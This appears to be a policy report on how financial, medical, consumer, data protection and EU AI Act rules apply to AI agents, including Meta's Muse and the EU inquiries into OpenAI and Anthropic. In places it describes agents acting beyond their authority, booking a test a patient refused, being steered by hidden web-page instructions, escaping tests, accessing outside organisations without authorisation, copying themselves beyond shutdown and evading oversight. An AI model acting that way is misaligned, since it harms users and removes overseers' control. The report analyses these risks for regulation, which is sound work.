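The SEC and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, regulate American brokers. FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report covers agents as a new subject but does not change the rules. FINRA's rules and the securities laws "continue to apply" when firms use generative AI, according to a passage quoted in Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026).

FINRA warns that an agent may act without a person's approval, go beyond what its user wanted or had authority to permit, take many steps that are hard to reconstruct afterwards, and expose or misuse sensitive data. For generative AI in general, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the monitoring FINRA describes: logs of prompts and outputs, a record of which model version the firm used and when, and regular human checks for errors or bias. A broker that followed these suggestions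 would have much of the evidence needed to explain an unexpected trade.

In further observations on 27 January 2026, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* compared agents with employees. Agents lack the tacit knowledge that people gain at work, and they may be less predictable than ordinary supervision assumes. This is a practical problem for brokers because FINRA's supervision rule is about people, whose managers review their work and who know they can lose their licence, whereas agents have no licence. Some firms are nevertheless exploring agents that generate trading strategies and execute the orders with varying degrees of oversight, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. FINRA has asked firms for their views, so its position may develop.

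The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) supervises the country's banks, insurers and markets. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk that would apply to all financial institutions and cover agents. Each institution would list its uses of AI and rate them by impact, complexity and the institution's reliance on them. Reliance is the important measure for agents because it rises as human involvement falls. An agent that drafts loan letters for an employee to send would need lighter controls than one that sends them itself.

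MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance with them when it judges how risky the firm is. A bank therefore has a stronger reason to follow them than IMDA's voluntary framework for agents. The institution's board and senior management would be responsible, as they are in Britain.

### When many agents act alike

The controls described so far apply to one firm at a time, so they can miss a danger that arises when many firms use agents built on the same model. These agents may interpret a news story the same way and react within seconds of one another. A false story, or hidden instructions in a web page they all read, could mislead them all at once.

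Suppose 40 asset managers each have an agent with a 10% chance each day of selling £5 million of shares in the same bank. On average, four agents sell, for £20 million in total. If the agents decide independently, ten or more sell on roughly one day in 200. If they all run on one model and react identically, all 40 sell on one day in ten, putting £200 million of shares on the market at once. The average is the same in both cases, and so is each firm's own risk assessment. No firm has exceeded its limits, and each firm's kill function can cancel only that firm's orders.

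Real agents would differ more than this, because firms give them different instructions, data and limits. The danger also depends on agents that trade without approval, which still seem uncommon. According to Legal 500, a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026 found that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Firms mostly used them to support decisions that people made and carried out. People who rely on the same model's advice can still trade in the same direction, only more slowly.

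Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage their dependence on technology suppliers, report major incidents, and consider how hard it would be to replace a supplier of an important service. EU supervisors also oversee suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is training AI models.

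The UK regime for critical third parties works similarly. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then set resilience requirements for those services.

Both regimes therefore suit the kind of disruption they were written for, such as an outage of one model that stops 40 banks' agents. A defective update that made every agent misread a currency would probably be covered too. But if the model works normally and 40 agents sell for the same plausible reason, no service has failed. DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems, so correctly executed sales do not qualify.

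Firms can reduce part of the risk themselves. In its October guidance, the FCA tells them to stress-test their AI, keep fallback options and understand how much they rely on suppliers, including on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A fallback model helps in an outage but doesn't stop firms from selling at the same time, and one firm can't see which models its competitors use.

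Only an authority with information from many firms could detect the pattern early. The FCA's *Mills Review* argues that as AI moves from recommending to acting, risk shifts from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm. It recommends that the FCA use AI tools to monitor for such risks. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has discussed limiting or stopping trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. EU trading venues must already be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement. A halt works whatever the cause, including identical agents, but it comes after prices have fallen.

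### Medical software that changes after approval

Medical regulators traditionally approve one version of a device. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that improves with new data, so a 2022 law lets the FDA approve some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

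According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker of a program that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it every quarter on images from new hospitals. It could promise to release a new version only if the program still finds at least 90% of cases and correctly clears at least 90% of healthy patients. A version that meets the conditions needs no new submission. A change outside the plan usually needs one, and the plan can't cover turning the tuberculosis program into one that diagnoses cancer.

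The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and the first conformity assessment covered it. This may be the clearest way for providers to handle agents that change after release.

Such a plan only works for changes that somebody can describe beforehand. It could cover replacing the language model inside an agent if it named the tests that the new model had to pass. It could hardly cover habits that an agent picks up from its stored memories, because nobody can predict them. The maker would have to clear the memory regularly, keep it out of clinical decisions, or retest the agent as memories accumulate.

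### Medical software that acts

American law distinguishes software that advises a clinician from software that replaces one. Some decision-support software falls outside the definition of a medical device, but only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that acts with no clinician present can't meet that condition. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for the exclusion either.

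Regulators have approved medical devices that act alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the image. Automated insulin systems go further, adjusting a patient's dose every few minutes based on readings from a glucose sensor. The EU assigns its highest risk class, class III, to therapeutic devices whose built-in diagnosis largely determines the treatment, such as closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators.

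These devices each do one thing. An insulin system has one main measurement, one drug and a maximum dose, so its maker can test the whole range of what it might do. An agent in a hospital can read notes, draft letters, order tests and change appointments. Many of these actions are administrative, and EU device law has no obvious class for them. The rule for diagnostic software refers to software that provides information for decisions, and the class III rule covers treatment, so neither fits an action like booking a test.

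### The MedScan example

Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this gap with a hypothetical program, MedScan AI, from an Indian company. Trained on 2.5 million chest X-rays, it estimates the probability of tuberculosis, pneumonia or cancer, retrieves the patient's earlier images and notes, and drafts a report and a referral letter. In some primary health centres in the Indian state of Karnataka, where no physician is on duty, it also handles a defined class of low-risk follow-ups. It schedules the appointment, orders a sputum test and messages the patient, with no human involved at that moment.

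The book then checks the program against the rules. India's Medical Devices Rules cover the software as a device, the data protection act covers the patient's data, and national ethical guidelines add non-binding advice. If the company sold the program in the EU, it would need an outside assessment as a medical device, which would make it high-risk under the AI Act. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that MedScan could comply with all of this, but that no rule specifically governed its authority to order the test.

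The book describes two ways this could go wrong. In one, a retrieved note reads "patient declines further testing", and the agent books the test anyway. In the other, an update made under an approved change plan leads the agent to order tests for findings that nobody authorised it to act on. The book claims that none of the satisfied rules would have prevented or recorded either failure.

As an example of the second failure, suppose a health centre screens 2,000 people, of whom 20 have tuberculosis. The first version of the program finds 90% of the cases and correctly clears 95% of the healthy patients, so the agent orders 18 + 99 = 117 tests. The next version finds 95% of the cases but clears only 92% of the healthy patients, so the agent orders 19 + 158 = 177 tests. Both versions meet the 90% conditions in the change plan above. The update found one more patient and added 59 unnecessary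 tests, but nobody decided that this was a good trade-off, because the plan covered only the accuracy of the image reading and not the tests the agent ordered as a result.

The claim that no rule would prevent or record these failures is too strong for the EU. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to deal with foreseeable risks, and ordering a test that a patient has refused is surely foreseeable. Under Article 12, the system would probably have to log the booking. The claim is much more convincing in Karnataka, where the AI Act doesn't apply.

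Darapaneni and colleagues also scored six sets of AI rules, including the AI Act, from 0 to 3 on how specifically they address each part of such a system. The rules averaged 2.3 each for the training data and the model, but 0.3 for the agent, where four of the six scored zero. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are their own readings, and their scale scores general duties lower than specific ones. Giving more weight to general duties such as Article 9 would narrow the gap.

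Responsibility for a missed case is also uncertain. If MedScan overlooks tuberculosis and the patient goes home for six months, the company may be liable for a defective product. A physician who carelessly relied on the result may also be liable. If the centre has no physician, Darapaneni and colleagues place responsibility on the state health department that configured the system to act.

Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to check each order against limits outside the trading algorithm. A health department could close the gap in a similar way, by placing a check between MedScan and the hospital's ordering system. The check would contain a list of findings the agent may act on and a monthly maximum for each test. A maximum of 130 tests would have stopped the updated program from ordering the other 47. The refused test would be harder to catch because a simple check can't interpret a sentence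 in a patient's notes, so the clinic would have to record refusals in a separate field that the software could read.

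## Personal agents under consumer and data protection law

A personal agent acts for a consumer, for example by shopping, booking or handling messages. Britain has no law written for such agents, so its regulators apply the consumer and data protection law that already covers websites and call centres. In late 2026 they had to do this quickly, because Meta was about to launch its Muse agent in Britain.

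### What the four regulators expect

Four British authorities share responsibility for regulating personal agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, the Information Commission's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, the FCA supervises finance, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. They work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*.

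The regulators welcomed these agents but warned that they may "amplify and accelerate risks", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). Their main legal point was that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". If a shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a faulty kettle, the shop has misled her, just as if an employee had said it. The CMA had already taken this position in guidance for businesses. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) describes the guidance as not legally binding, but the consumer law behind it is. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide cases and impose fines itself, according to a paper published by the OECD.

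The joint statement also asks businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission to act, who is responsible for mistakes, and how consumers learn of any commercial interest behind a recommendation. An agent that earns commission from one airline could choose that airline's flights without showing the user cheaper ones. Consumers already seem wary of letting AI buy for them. Lewis Silkin cites a survey from a later DRCF report in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

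On 16 November the same regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers, in a letter published by the DRCF (2026). They expect firms to contact regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check every later product change against them. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

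Ignoring the request for early contact does not break the law, but data protection law does impose a narrower duty. A firm must assess the impact of processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and must consult the ICO before starting if it can't reduce that risk. A firm that believes it has reduced the risk enough can launch without consulting the ICO.

The expectation about product changes matters more for agents than for most software. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that an update can change the legal position if it gives an agent new data, lets it take a new action or removes some human oversight, even if the product's purpose stays the same. For example, a retailer might let an outside agent check order status but want to assess a refund feature separately. If the contract gives the supplier a general right to update its service,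 the supplier could switch that feature on without asking. Legal 500 advises companies to agree in advance which changes need notice, testing or approval.

### The launch of Muse

Meta launched its AI agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, as an app and inside WhatsApp. By then it had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*. Users can connect Muse to their email, calendar and shopping apps. Sainsbury's, easyJet and other companies signed agreements with Meta, but Muse can also use the ordinary websites of companies that offer no connection, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). A small shop may therefore receive orders from Muse without having agreed to anything.

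Meta says that Muse can't buy anything or send an email without the user's approval, and that a separate "security agent" checks its actions against the user's permissions. In the week before the launch, Reuters reported that Meta employees had raised concerns about the app. Muse had reminded one of them to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and had sent another a message containing random bank balances. According to The Paypers, most of the reported problems are understood to come from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

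The CMA spent several weeks talking to Meta before the launch. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that Meta had changed its terms and conditions "to make them fairer", according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant*. The CMA did not identify the clauses, as Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes. Under British law a term is unfair, and doesn't bind the consumer, if, contrary to good faith, it tilts the contract significantly against the consumer. A clause that made users pay for everything their agent bought, even when it ignored their spending limit, would be an obvious candidate. Other developers can learn little from the case because it is not public whether Meta's terms contained such a clause.

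Fairer terms also do not change the software itself. Cardell said the CMA now had to examine how Muse works in practice and would act if it had concerns.

According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme to let the regulator scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. Before the launch, the ICO had told Meta that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data.

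The ICO announced no timetable for Meta's reports and no list of events they must cover, so it is unclear whether Meta would have to report something like the Signal reminder. Meta could presumably leave a voluntary scheme without penalty, but the ICO would keep its powers to demand information and to fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The people in the inbox

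The ICO's mention of the wider public points to the hardest data protection problem with personal agents. If Nadia connects an agent to her email and asks it to move a dental appointment, it may search her inbox for the dentist's message and open an email from her brother about his depression. The company that runs the agent has then processed his name, his address and information about his health, although he never installed the agent or accepted its terms. Nadia's approval doesn't protect him, because the agent asks for it before sending a message, when it has already read his email.

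Processing somebody's data without their agreement can be lawful, because consent is only one of several legal grounds. A company can also rely on its own or somebody else's legitimate interests, provided these outweigh the effect on the person concerned. That could justify reading an email in which a friend confirms dinner. Processing health data must also meet one of a short list of conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. Nadia can't give that consent for her brother, and none of the other conditions clearly applies.

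Email companies have faced a version of this problem for decades, since their spam filters scan messages from people who aren't customers. An agent also interprets the messages it reads, may store them in memory and may pass details to another company while completing a task.

Nadia is exempt because data protection law doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, but the company that supplies the agent is not. Legal 500 lists what such a company should settle before it opens an inbox: which data the agent needs, the legal ground for using it, how to inform the people affected, and whether the company needs a new impact assessment. The company doesn't have to notify each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Nadia's brother would have to guess that she uses an agent before he could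 look for a notice or object.

### Technical limits or a review policy

Data protection law requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", and requires companies by default to process only the data necessary for each purpose. There is a good argument that a policy of having staff review the agent's conduct every three months isn't enough, because the review doesn't reduce the number of emails the agent opens. Software can limit the data processed by restricting the search to messages from the dentist, ending the access once the appointment has moved, and keeping nothing in memory.

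The ICO also wants the degree of autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, with guardrails, permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent can do with personal data, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Like Singapore's framework, the ICO suggests tying each agent to an owner, and it also suggests giving each agent a set purpose. One of its reasons is the security risk that malicious instructions reaching one agent could spread across every system connected to it.

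A company could argue that a policy and an occasional check are enough, because the law requires only "appropriate" measures, which lets it consider cost and risk, and the ICO cites least-privilege access only as an emerging approach. That may well be true for an agent that reads public train timetables. The argument is weak for an agent with access to an inbox, because the default rule applies to the data the company actually processes, regardless of what its staff intended or later review.

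Limits of this kind are easiest to set when the company knows the task in advance. But the ICO's definition of an agent, quoted in National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), includes goals that are "intermediate, self-defined objectives". To move Nadia's appointment, the agent might check her calendar, then her work rota, then her husband's calendar to see who can collect the children. Each step is sensible, but the law requires the company to specify its purposes when it collects the data, and it did not specify these.

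The ICO also doubts that one general explanation at the start is enough when the agent's sources and recipients can change with each run. It suggests that notifications and approval steps may be needed during the task, even if they add "friction". Nadia would learn more from extra prompts but would also tire of them. An agent limited to one sender's emails would need fewer.

### Decisions made only by software

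Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there can use automated decisions more widely, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, but must inform people, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request.

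Both versions treat a decision as automated if a person's involvement is only nominal. If a landlord tells her personal agent to answer enquiries about a flat and choose ten of the 60 applicants for a viewing, and she never looks at the other 50, the agent alone has rejected them. Letting a flat is a business activity, so the household exemption doesn't apply and she has the same duties as a letting agency, though she may not know it.

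It is less clear that losing a viewing is significant enough for the rule to apply. In a city with hundreds of similar flats it probably isn't, but in a small town with two it might be. The ICO made automated decisions one of the six themes of its call for evidence on agents, and it is preparing a statutory code of practice on the subject, according to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026).

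### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. They must learn this by the first interaction at the latest. The company that makes Nadia's agent therefore has to build in the announcement, and Nadia doesn't have to make it herself. The company can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

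The rule protects anyone who interacts with the agent, including people who have never heard of the company behind it. The results below follow from the article's wording.

| What a personal agent does | Does the duty to inform apply? |
|---|---|
| Phones a restaurant and speaks to a waiter | Yes, at the start of the call |
| Exchanges emails with a plumber while the user does something else | Yes, in the first email |
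| Drafts an email that the user reads, approves and sends | Probably not, since the user is the one writing to the recipient |
| Fills in a booking form that software processes | No, because nobody is interacting with it |
| Negotiates a refund with the company's own agent | No, unless an employee joins the conversation |

The last row is difficult in practice because an agent that contacts a company can't always tell whether software or an employee will answer, and a conversation that begins with a chatbot may end with a person. A provider would be wise to have its agent identify itself every time. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, whoever receives it. But a mark on the text wouldn't identify the agent's user or the limits that user had set.

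British consumer law has no equivalent general duty. The CMA tells businesses to disclose an AI if knowing about it might affect people's decisions, according to SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law*. That protects a customer who talks to a shop's agent, but it does little for the waiter who takes a call from a customer's agent, because he is not a consumer in that conversation.

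The rules on misleading consumers assume that a person reads the page, so they are also harder to apply when an agent reads it instead. A shop could hide instructions on its website for visiting agents to rank its kettle first. If the agent then recommends the kettle and the user approves the purchase, the shop has probably misled a consumer into a decision. If the agent buys the kettle by itself, within a £40 limit the user set earlier, the shop could argue that no consumer made a decision. A court would probably look for a way to reject that argument, since the user chose the agent and pays the bill.

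### How far existing law stretches

The British regulators acted quickly. They issued their joint statement less than four weeks before Muse launched, and Meta had changed its terms by the launch date. The EU's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Existing law also covers harms of any size, so the CMA can act on a single unfair term and Nadia's brother can complain about a single email. California's Attorney General also used consumer law to sue OpenAI.

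Data protection law can apply even to incidents during testing. The attack on Hugging Face did not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, but in October the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has announced no findings. Data protection law applies only where an agent handled personal data, so it would not cover an agent that damaged a company's servers without handling any such data.

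Regulators acknowledge that some cases don't fit clearly within existing law. Malcolm (2026) writes for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that agents raise "novel questions", such as the security risks of data permissions that keep changing. The ICO has also told the government that current methods of training the underlying models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law. That problem affects every personal agent, and changing Muse's settings can't solve it. In finance, the FCA warns that agents can blur the line between regulated and unregulated activity.

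The timing also favours companies that launch first. The ICO's call for evidence closed on 20 November, four days before Muse launched, and its guidance is due in spring 2027. Until then, a developer has to work out for itself whether its agent may read a stranger's health information in a customer's inbox. A cautious company may keep its agent out of inboxes while a bolder one gains millions of users. Malcolm writes that the ICO will act against organisations that rush to market without considering privacy, but that action would come after the agent had read the emails.

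Consumer law is also limited to dealings between people and businesses. Loosemore points out that personal agents will use public services too, where a mistake can lose somebody a benefit or a visa, and that no senior figure in government has published a position on this. Data protection law would still apply to a tax office or a council that dealt with Muse. The CMA's guidance would not cover whether such a body should accept a benefits claim that an agent had filled in, or who should answer for a false statement on the form.

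## Systemic risk: EU duties on the models behind agents

Consumer and data protection law apply to whoever runs a personal agent. The EU's AI Act also places duties on the company that trained the underlying model, whatever the agent is used for. As Staes-Polet explains in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, one chapter of the Act applies to the model and another to the finished system. A flight-booking agent that isn't high-risk can therefore run on a model whose provider has some of the heaviest duties in the Act.

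In April 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said agents are covered "mainly" through the rules on general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026). The AI Act places few duties on such a system unless it is high-risk or deals directly with people. For a general assistant, most of the obligations apply to the model.

### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that crosses the threshold of 10^25 computing operations is only presumed to have such capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

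A company can check its training budget against a computing threshold before it has a finished model to test. But the threshold is a poor measure of what a model can do as an agent. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, then uses a little more training to teach it to run code for hours and correct its own mistakes. The total stays well below the threshold, but the model can now finish jobs that used to need a person at every step.

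The Commission can designate models below the threshold to cover cases like this. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, number of business users and capability test results. The entry on capabilities includes autonomy and the tools a model can access, and the Commission considers that either can be decisive. Tools are an awkward criterion because the model's provider often doesn't choose them. For example, a travel company that connects a model to a payment service changes the agent but not the model. The Commission would presumably have to assess how well the model uses tools in general.

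### A definition without a number

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also, as Gardhouse and colleagues paraphrase the definition, significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society more broadly, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Unlike the American state laws, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or sum of money.

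The EU definition can therefore cover harm that cannot be measured in deaths, injuries or dollars. If thousands of agents used one model to deceive voters before an election, they might injure nobody and damage no property, yet the effect on society could be significant. The harm also does not have to come from a single incident. However, companies have less certainty about which risks the definition covers, because it is easier to check whether a risk exceeds $1 billion than whether it is "significant".

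The words "specific to" also narrow the definition. A booking agent that overcharges a million customers does harm at scale, but a much weaker model could do the same, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. Gardhouse and colleagues make this criticism about discrimination, citing research in which language models associated Muslims with violence and CV-screening systems disadvantaged applicants by gender and race. They argue that the definition confuses what counts as a systemic risk with which models need strict rules. If regulators attribute such bias to the way customers use a model, the bias may escape scrutiny at the stage where correcting it would work best.

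The high-risk rules already cover recruitment, but they place the main burden on the company that built the recruitment agent, which can't retrain the model. The argument for leaving recruitment to those rules is that a separate set of duties makes sense only for dangers that the strongest models create.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail, and its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, but it still has the same duties under the Act and must show another way that it meets them.

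Researchers disagree about the legal effect of signing the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code gives a provider a presumption of conformity. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only harmonised standards can do that, and that none exists yet for general-purpose models. The second reading fits Article 55 better, because the article allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance but reserves the presumption for standards. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone.

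Every signatory must assess four named risks. The examples here are illustrations of how each could arise with an agent.

| Risk named in the Code | Example with an agent |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | An agent plans each step of making a toxin for somebody with no training |
| Loss of control | An agent copies itself to an outside server, where its developer can't shut it down |
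| Cyber attack | An agent finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's network and exploits it |
| Harmful manipulation | Agents hold long private conversations with voters to mislead them |

A provider must also look for other systemic risks that follow from what its model can do. The Code's list of things to consider includes the model's ability to evade human oversight, keep learning after release, and collude with other AI systems.

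The evaluations must show what the model can do with tools and supporting software, which it will have inside an agent. To test for cyber attack capabilities, for example, testers would need to give the model a terminal and a practice network and let it work for hours, because a question-and-answer test on security would not be enough. The provider combines such results with scenarios, estimates of harm, user feedback and evidence gathered after release. Independent outside evaluators also play an important part.

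The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. These include risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, and a safety margin for uncertainty, improvements in capability and the limits of the tests. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, the company must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

If one company refuses to release any model that breaks into a practice network in more than 10% of attempts, and another sets its limit at 40%, only the second would release a model that succeeds in 25% of attempts. Both companies could be following the Code, because it asks them to choose measures they consider "appropriate" and to justify the choice. The AI Office would have to show that the second company's justification was inadequate.

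The Code is least detailed on how to control an agent once it is running. Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific model-level measures for oversight or emergency stops, only a brief reference to making the model's reasoning transparent. The Code lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and tools for monitoring incidents, but a provider can decide these are unnecessary.

Signatories send the AI Office their general safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a report on it. If they act in good faith, they can delay the report by up to 15 business days, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the office reads how its provider tested it.

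Article 55 also requires providers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it sets no number of days. The Code adds a structured report, including the results of the provider's investigation and proposals for what the authorities should do. The duty to report depends on a link between the model and the harm, which is often hard to establish with agents. If a booking agent corrupts a hotel's reservation system, the cause could be the model, the travel company's instructions or the hotel's own software, and the model's provider may have records only for the model.

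### Models used only inside the company

The Act probably does not cover an unreleased model while its developer uses it only for research and testing, but lawyers dispute this. The question matters because many of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying, in a September 2026 commentary for Internet Law Review, points out that the Act's definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market. On this reading, the duties to evaluate, secure and report begin only with release in the EU. If a model broke out of a test in July and went on sale in October, its developer would not have breached those duties in July.

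Other parts of the Act support wider coverage. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Providers must also notify the Commission while a model is still in training if they expect it to cross the threshold. A recital exempts a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties.

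The wording seems to lead to these results, though a court could reject any of them.

| How the company uses the model | Do the systemic-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Sells it in the EU and keeps testing it internally | Yes |
| Has not released it, but relies on it to run a service it sells | Probably |
| Tests it before a planned release | Disputed |
| Experiments on it and never intends to release it | Probably not |

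Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, the news site Arab48 reported in October 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans argue that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would let the Commission focus on how the companies assess risk, but it would still need to explain why the research exemption does not apply.

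### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, so an agent that runs on an older model may be using one that does not yet meet them.

The Commission can now demand documents and information under Article 91. If the reply is insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 15 million euro limit applies only to companies with turnover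 below 500 million euros. A company with turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two groups of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second, which has little to do with agents, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

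In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agent attacks, namely OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. The AI Office considered the documents that the two companies had already disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Lawyers were already disputing whether the Act applied to these incidents, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

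The Commission followed up on 6 November by asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Virkkunen explained the reason to journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies do report incidents, but the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A better reporting form would solve only part of this problem, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

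The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not fined either company.

Formal proceedings would also be politically difficult, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile for similar reasons.

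### Divided supervision, self-regulation and staffing

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the EU's institutions can supervise agents well, even where the Act's duties are adequate. One reason is that the AI Office and national authorities share the work. When a firm builds an agent on another company's model, each supervisor would hold only part of the evidence after an accident. Even where the AI Office supervises both the agent and the model, it needs national authorities for any physical coercion, such as forcing entry to a building.

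A national authority must respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, but the Commission can choose whether to act against a model after an incident.

They object to self-regulation because companies helped write the Code and then decide how to apply it. Toward the end of the drafting, critics complained that several large American providers had privileged access and too much influence on the final text. The Act also does not require any authority to approve a model before release. In a November open letter, the Future Society, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell warned European leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including those about evaluation results and the computation used in training.

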